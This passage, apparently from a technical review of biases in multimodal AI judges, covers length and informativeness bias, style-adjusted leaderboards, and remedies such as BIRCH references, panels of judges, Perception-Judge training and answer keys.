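| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, original | MLLM-as-a-Judge, equal length | VL-RewardBench, original | VL-RewardBench, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
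| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Most of the bias remained, so a preference for length can't easily explain all of it. But this part of the study rewrites answers, which may have made them worse. A judge that penalizes repetition would rate the padded answer lower, and because that answer was usually the less informative one, this would keep IB high. People also chose between the original answers, and some might have chosen differently after reading the padded ones.

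Zou and colleagues conclude that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. Their experiment shows only that the two overlap, because they did not vary length while holding informativeness constant.

### How often judges and people agree

This study treats the human choices as correct by definition, so people have 100% accuracy in both groups and an IB of zero. A second set of annotators would not do as well. For *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) collected votes from people who uploaded a picture and compared the answers of two anonymous models. They also asked three experts, all PhD students, to choose between the answers in 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time.

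If new annotators agreed with the original ones on 77% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge and chose the more informative answer equally often, the same calculation as before would give them an IB of about 19 points. This is only a rough guide because the data are different, but it is a more realistic baseline for a judge than zero.

The judges in Zou and colleagues' study date from 2023 to 2025. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, their agreement with people ranged from 56.21% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 67.63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On VL-RewardBench, it ranged from 44.76% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 61.12% for GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.55%. VL-RewardBench consists of difficult cases, some chosen because smaller LLaVA models had failed on them, so low agreement there is weak evidence of how the judges perform on ordinary questions. There seem to be no comparable results for multimodal judges released in 2026.

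GPT-4o's 66.45% isn't directly comparable to GPT-4V's 77.3% in the original MLLM-as-a-Judge study, because Zou and colleagues corrected some of the human choices and may have selected different pairs.

A judge can also rank models much as people do while often disagreeing with them about single answers, because the disagreements can cancel out in the averages. Chou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare models' answers to 500 questions about images. The resulting ranking of 16 models correlated at 0.973 with the ranking from more than 100,000 human votes. A shared preference for longer answers would also raise this correlation, so the high value is not evidence that either ranking measures correctness.

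### Style and correctness in text-only judges

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an older text-only study, examined how judges combine several criteria. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model with a baseline, and changed the prompt so that the judge had to state an overall preference and a separate preference on each of five criteria. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

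| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style correlated almost perfectly with the overall score, but this doesn't prove that style determined it. The judge gave all its preferences in one reply, so it may have chosen the better answer first and then preferred its style. The correlations were also calculated across whole models, from the tiny OPT-125M to versions of GPT-4. Very weak models do badly on nearly every criterion, which raises most of the correlations.

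In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the best-scoring model. Making them sarcastic cut its score by 96%, and compressing them as much as possible cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%, which would bring a score of 40 down to about 35. Sarcasm is a more extensive change, since it affects every sentence and a false fact affects only one, but a 13% loss is still small when every answer contains an important error.

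Feuer and colleagues' training results are an early case of scores rising without an increase in correctness. One version of Llama 3 8B rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto after further training on preferences, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The model did improve on safety, from 43.9 to 48.9. The researchers tested only one judge-based benchmark and warn against assuming that all such benchmarks behave the same way.

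### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Some leaderboards try to remove the influence of style statistically. The standard method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced there in August 2024, extends the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz).

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the weight of that difference. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A regression estimates the strengths and γ from the votes. The leaderboard ranks models by β, which estimates how they would do if their answers had the same style.

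For length, z is (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), where L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Chatbot Arena also counts headers, lists and bold text, each with its own weight, but length had by far the largest. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

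The adjusted ranking has been the default on that leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time. These rankings use human votes, but *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies the same regression to a text-only benchmark with an AI judge.

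Chou and colleagues estimated how length, markdown and other features of answers related to people's preferences in their 30,000 votes on answers about images. The weight for length was 0.27 overall, 0.46 for requests to describe a picture and 0.19 for homework problems, while the weights for markdown were close to zero. People also tended to prefer answers with more named entities, such as places and people (0.13), so they too have some preference for specific detail. Voters rejected both answers in only 11% of the comparisons of descriptions, against 31% for homework. Chou and colleagues suggest that people may choose by style when both descriptions are acceptable.

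Adjustment changes some leaderboards much more than others. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers choose between code completions, adjusting for length and response time hardly changed the broad tiers of models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a text-only leaderboard run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, switching on the site's own adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

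There is no good evidence that adjusting for formatting made the rankings more or less accurate, though the new order may look more plausible. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of capability, and the adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with every one, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 with the formatting adjustment and to 0.635 with the full adjustment. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the models matched to the Epoch index, so the comparison with that index can't show whether their large moves in the rankings were improvements.

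Better models may also write longer and better-organised answers. If a model's answers are longer because they give more correct detail about pictures, the regression can attribute part of the model's advantage to length and lower its rating. If voters simply like long answers, the same calculation removes a real bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and cannot separate these cases. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies presentation while the content stays fixed. Until then, they recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

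## Trials of remedies

A leaderboard that adjusts for style corrects the ranking after votes are collected. Other remedies change the grading itself, and their costs differ widely. Adding a sentence to the prompt costs almost nothing, while extra judge calls multiply the cost and training a new judge requires specialised hardware. Using only questions whose answers a program can check is cheap but excludes many tasks.

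A remedy should also keep the score useful. A prompt that made the judge give every answer a 5 would remove the framing effect, but it would also make it impossible to tell good answers from bad ones by their scores.

### Warnings and reasoning

A warning in the prompt targets a bias the tester already knows about. Many judges already get such a warning. Park and colleagues tell the judge to avoid bias from length or style, and the CALM prompts of Ye and colleagues tell it to ignore length. In those text-only tests, padding still changed up to 11% of verdicts, beyond the changes expected from noise. The warning may have reduced the bias, but it did not remove it.

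Hwang and colleagues tested several prompting strategies, but only on FRAME, their own benchmark of generated pictures. Some strategies reduced the inflation from altered pictures, but none eliminated it. Even the partial improvements may be overstated, because the researchers picked the most effective version of each alteration, such as the best of seven border widths. If they chose the width under the standard prompt and reused it with a new prompt, the rise in scores would probably shrink even if the new prompt did nothing, because the luck in the original choice would not repeat. Printing the whole instruction on the picture is a better alteration for testing whether a warning in the prompt helps, because its effect was clearly too large to be luck.

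Asking judges to reason before scoring is meant to stop them from giving a score without checking the evidence. MM-JudgeBias, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes six pairs of judges that can be compared with and without reasoning. Four pairs use the same model with reasoning off and on, while the two Qwen3-VL pairs use separately trained versions. The table averages the published results over the five breaking changes (BD) and the four neutral ones (BC).

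| Judge | BD, no reasoning | BD, reasoning | BC, no reasoning | BC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.782 | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.678 | 0.764 | 0.834 | 0.881 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.610 | 0.669 | 0.827 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.517 | 0.649 | 0.861 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.538 | 0.580 | 0.854 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.627 | 0.464 | 0.876 | 0.893 |

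With reasoning, all six judges were steadier under neutral changes. The largest gain was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score for an answer starting at 8 would move by about 0.3 points less. Lower repeat noise can't explain much of the Claude results, because the variation between runs was almost the same with and without reasoning. Five of the six judges also lowered their scores more after breaking changes when they used reasoning. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, did much worse, though its two versions may differ in ways other than reasoning.

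The neutral changes in MM-JudgeBias alter the question or the image, so these gains do not show that reasoning protects a judge from a confidently worded answer. Reasoning also makes grading slower and more expensive because the judge generates more text.

### Swaps, rubrics and combinations

Soumik's text-only study of markdown also compared nine methods of pairwise grading, from a minimal prompt to combinations of several fixes. Two methods need only one call, like the minimal prompt. One gives the judge a rubric with five criteria, and the other tells it to analyse the answers step by step before choosing. Swapping uses two calls, with the answers in opposite orders, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another method takes a majority vote over three calls to the same model. One combination puts the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in one prompt and runs it in both orders, in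 two calls.

The trial measured the judges' agreement with human votes on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark built by other researchers. Agreement rose with a p-value below 0.05 in five of the 20 combinations of judge and method.

| Judge | Method | Calls | Gain in agreement (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 2 | 11.5 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 2 | 7.5 | below 0.0001 |
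| Claude Sonnet 4 | Step-by-step analysis | 1 | 7.3 | 0.0009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Swap | 2 | 4.7 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Combined | 2 | 4.5 | 0.011 |

Soumik says in one place that three gains survive a correction for 20 tests, and in another that two do. The p-values in the table support three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. With 400 comparisons, the study could not reliably detect gains below 4 or 5 points.

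With the combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 69.5% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini cost about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude cost about $0.015.

Swapping the order of the answers targets position bias, which was at most 0.04 for these judges. Some of the gain in agreement with people may instead come from ties, because the method turns an unstable verdict into a tie, which counts as correct whenever the human label is also a tie. Swapping can't correct the judges' preference for markdown. If a judge prefers the answer with headings in either position, both calls produce the same verdict and the method keeps it, so higher agreement doesn't mean that this preference shrank.

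### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority vote of several gradings, which reduces errors that vary from one grading to the next but not errors that most of the gradings share. Yang and colleagues used a correlation, ρ, to measure how much text-only judges share their errors. At ρ = 0 the votes are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are all right or all wrong on any given question.

Their model gives each question its own probability q that a vote on it will be correct. For a judge with an average accuracy of p,

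q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1.

The beta distribution describes how q varies between questions. When ρ is high, most questions have a q near 0 or 1, so extra votes repeat the same verdict. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes would be right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. With ρ = 0.7, the model gives 80.5% for three votes and 80.7% for five for the same judge.

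The real judges were in this high range on LLMBar. Repeated votes from one MiniMax judge had a ρ between 0.664 and 0.706, and those from one Qwen3 judge between 0.944 and 0.972. The model's predictions of panel accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed the votes were independent were off by 7.8. Five votes cost five times as much as one, so nearly all the extra money spent on these judges was wasted.

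Panels with judges from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. They may still do somewhat better than one judge voting repeatedly, but sharing a prompt seems to be enough to make many of their errors coincide. Whether a panel reduces framing effects depends on whether its members react to the wording in the same way. In Soumik's study, four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, so a vote among all five would usually favor markdown.

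In a debate, two judges see each other's arguments and can change their verdicts, so one can in principle correct the other. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the small Qwen3-4B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 24.3 points from the first round, to 89.7%. However, GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on the same benchmark, so using only the stronger judge would have done as well with fewer calls. The 24.3-point gain is also hard to interpret because records of unreadable replies are missing.

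### Writing a reference before grading

If none of the judges uses the image, extra votes add no evidence from it. A judge can instead describe the relevant evidence in words and compare the answers with that description. This remedy is meant for judges that read a picture correctly but do not use what they see, a failure that Park and colleagues found in their planted-error tests.

In the simplest version, the judge answers the question itself before grading. For the bicycle photograph, it would write "There are four bicycles" and compare the candidate answers with that. Zou and colleagues tested this method alongside BIRCH, their own more elaborate method. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with people on MLLM-as-a-Judge. As before, informativeness bias is the gap in agreement between the two groups of pairs.

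| Method | Overall | People chose the more informative answer | People chose the less informative answer | Informativeness bias (points) | Length bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Judge's own answer | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.3 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as a reference, both of its biases shrank, but its overall agreement with people also fell slightly. The reference was often too short. In one case, the judge rejected an answer for correctly describing a sign's position, which its own answer had not mentioned. Results for the other seven judges were mixed, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.6. Giving the judge its own caption of the picture was no better. A caption describes the picture in general and can easily omit the disputed detail, such as whether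 a park's name is visible.

### BIRCH, step by step

BIRCH builds its reference out of the candidate answers, so the reference covers the details that the judge needs to check.

1. The judge compares each candidate with the image and writes a corrected version. It fixes false claims and removes unsupported ones with an explanation. In the published example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model is impossible to confirm.
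2. The judge merges the corrected versions into one reference that keeps every valid detail.
3. The judge compares the original candidates with the reference and picks the better one.

Suppose an image shows four bicycles leaning against a brick wall, and the candidate answers are "There are four bicycles" and "There are five bicycles, leaning against a brick wall". The reference should read "There are four bicycles, leaning against a brick wall." The judge can then credit the longer answer for mentioning the wall and easily see that its count is wrong.

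The next table shows how often each judge agreed with people before and after the remedy, and the change in informativeness bias where Zou and colleagues report it.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, ordinary | MLLM-as-a-Judge, BIRCH | VL-RewardBench, ordinary | VL-RewardBench, BIRCH | Change in bias, MLLM-as-a-Judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 75.78% | 61.12% | 66.95% | −14.2 |
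| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28% | 75.12% | 59.46% | 64.52% | −17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% | 73.37% | 56.25% | 61.08% | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.63% | 73.37% | 57.55% | 61.49% | not given |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 71.17% | 56.01% | 60.01% | −10.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19% | 63.11% | 54.72% | 57.45% | −2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 61.54% | 48.83% | 52.03% | not given |
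| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 59.48% | 44.76% | 47.32% | not given |

Every judge improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, BIRCH raised five of the eight judges above 68%, the score a program would get by always picking the more informative answer.

GPT-4o's preference for more informative answers fell less than its measured bias did. The published accuracies imply that it picked the more informative answer in about 82% of pairs with the ordinary prompt and about 79% with BIRCH, while people picked it in 68%. Much of the fall in measured bias came from GPT-4o making fewer errors of every kind. Even with BIRCH, it agreed with people in fewer than half of the pairs where they had chosen the less informative answer.

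### When the judge misreads the image

BIRCH depends on the judge to correct the answers, so a misreading can end up in the reference. In one published failure, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but one candidate gave 5.2 million and the judge copied that mistake into the reference. A wrong reference can make the correct answer look wrong. In the bicycle example, a judge that counted five bicycles would change the correct answer, "four", to "five".

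The results by model fit this weakness. The judges with the weakest vision, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, gained only about 3 points on each benchmark. Phi-4-multimodal also gained little, though Zou and colleagues attribute this to its low initial bias.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the references for correctness. References by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two sets of original answers. This suggests that even a weak judge corrects more errors than it introduces. But GPT-5 was itself a judge, and a merged reference usually contains more detail than either candidate, so GPT-5's scores may partly reflect the bias that BIRCH is meant to reduce. Human checks of a sample of references would be more convincing.

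A judge can choose the wrong answer even with a correct reference. In one failure, on a question about what a balloon contained, the judge had a reliable reference but preferred a more informative answer that did not name the contents to one that correctly said a light gas.

BIRCH needs no training. It adds only one call because the judge corrects and merges the answers in a single step. On one graphics processor, BIRCH raised the average time per comparison for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

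Other groups built both benchmarks, which counts in BIRCH's favour, but the results depend on human choices that Zou and colleagues corrected. Although they applied the same corrections to every method, researchers looking for conflicts with the image are likely to correct choices in ways that favour a method built to find such conflicts.

### Training a judge on false visual claims

BIRCH changes the procedure and leaves the model as it is. Park and colleagues instead trained a judge, Perception-Judge, to mark down an answer with a false visual claim even when its reasoning is fluent. The training data has about 3,000 sets, each with an image, a question and three answers. In the bicycle example, the answers could be:

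- **Correct answer:** "There are four bicycles, so at least four people probably rode here."
- **False visual claim:** "There are five bicycles, so at least five people probably rode here."
- **False claim and bad reasoning:** "There are five bicycles, so at most two people rode here."

The correct answers come from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers to questions about images. Park and colleagues kept an answer only if a strong model, such as GPT-5, confirmed that it matched the stored solution. The model then listed three to six visible details that the question did not mention, such as counts or colours, and altered those details to write the two false copies. The researchers discarded any copy that still reached the correct final answer.

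During training, the judge ranks the three answers. Its reward is the share of the three pairwise preferences it gets right, so a perfect order gets 1, a partly correct one gets 2/3 or 1/3, and a fully reversed one gets 0. Output in the wrong format also gets 0.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the judge grade each set five times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of an attempt with reward R is

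A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If the five rewards were 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the mean would be 0.53, and the perfect ranking would have an advantage of about +1.4.

This reward has a weakness when the main goal is to separate right answers from wrong ones. A judge earns 2/3 for ranking the five-bicycle answer first, the correct answer second and the badly reasoned copy last. It also earns 2/3 for ranking the correct answer first and swapping the two wrong ones, although a wrong answer wins only in the first ranking.

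Training still reduced the errors considerably. The table gives results for Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the model that Park and colleagues started from.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, misread the picture | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Failed, read the picture correctly | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| All failures | 23.5% | 14.3% |

Failures after a correct reading fell by almost half, and failures after a misreading fell by a little under a third. This difference would be expected if the training mostly teaches a judge to use what it can already see.

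### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Park and colleagues built the planted-error test themselves, using images and questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge, and planted the same kind of error as in the training data. The fall from 23.5% to 14.3% therefore doesn't show whether Perception-Judge would catch unfamiliar kinds of error, such as an invented citation or a violation of physics.

Agreement with human ratings on MLLM-as-a-Judge is a broader check, because ordinary model answers contain many kinds of mistake, and the gains on it were much smaller. Flex-Judge's agreement with people on pairwise choices without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%, and the correlation between its scores and theirs rose from 0.404 to 0.466. For a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, agreement rose from 66.3% to 69.1% and the correlation from 0.419 to 0.457. People's choices also depend on qualities such as clarity, so even a large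 improvement in spotting false visual claims might raise agreement only a little.

Most of that improvement may be possible without the special data. Park and colleagues compared two versions of Flex-Judge trained on the same number of samples, one on ordinary preference pairs and the other on their ranked sets.

| Training data | Correlation with human scores | Pairwise agreement, no ties | Ranking distance (lower is better) |
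|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% | 0.515 |
| Ranked sets with planted errors | 0.476 | 64.8% | 0.500 |

Ordinary pairs accounted for about 70% of the gain in the first two columns, but hardly any of the gain in ranking several answers. This comparison doesn't cover the planted-error test, where the special data may matter more.

Training used eight high-end graphics processors, and a strong commercial model wrote the false answers. After training, grading needs no extra calls, so the method suits a team that grades very large numbers of answers. It requires access to the judge's weights, which rules out judges that developers offer only as a paid service.

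Perception-Judge may be less affected by framing because it catches more false claims, but its training does not target wording. The false copies keep the format and fluency of the correct answer, so the training never pairs a plainly worded correct answer with a more confident wrong one. A simple extension would be to add confidently worded false answers to the training sets, such as "There are clearly five bicycles."

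### Short answers and answer keys

The surest way to keep wording from affecting a score is to restrict answers to a fixed form, such as a number. A tester can ask, "How many bicycles are there? Reply with a number only," and have a program compare the reply with the stored answer, 4. Tone and padding then can't raise the score, and the same reply always gets the same score.

Scoring short answers against a key limits the range of tasks. It works well for counts, labels, chart readings and multiple-choice questions, but there are too many good ways to describe a street or explain a diagram for a key to cover them. Someone also has to write the keys, and if a key is wrong, every correct answer to that question is marked wrong. Short answers don't show the model's reasoning either, so a model that guesses among four options will be marked right about a quarter of the time.

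Giving an AI judge a reference answer lets it grade longer answers, but some of the scoring errors return. In the text-only EMBER test, Llama-3-8B rejected about half of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even though it had a reference answer. The multimodal judges in FOCUS also had reference answers, yet gave full marks to 15–22% of answers with planted errors. Short replies and a fixed comparison prevent most of these errors, and a reference answer helps much less when a judge has to interpret a paragraph.

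A tester can combine an automatic check with an AI judge by asking the model for an explanation followed by the short answer on a separate line. A program checks the short answer for accuracy, and the judge scores the explanation for clarity and detail. A confident-sounding explanation then can't raise the accuracy score, and readers can see both results. This works only for questions with a definite answer, but many questions about images have one.

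Answer keys remove the effect of framing on grading, but not on the model that answers. If the question mentions that a passer-by counted five bicycles, the model may reply "5" when it would otherwise have replied "4". The grading program will correctly mark the reply wrong, and the model's accuracy will fall because of the tester's phrasing.
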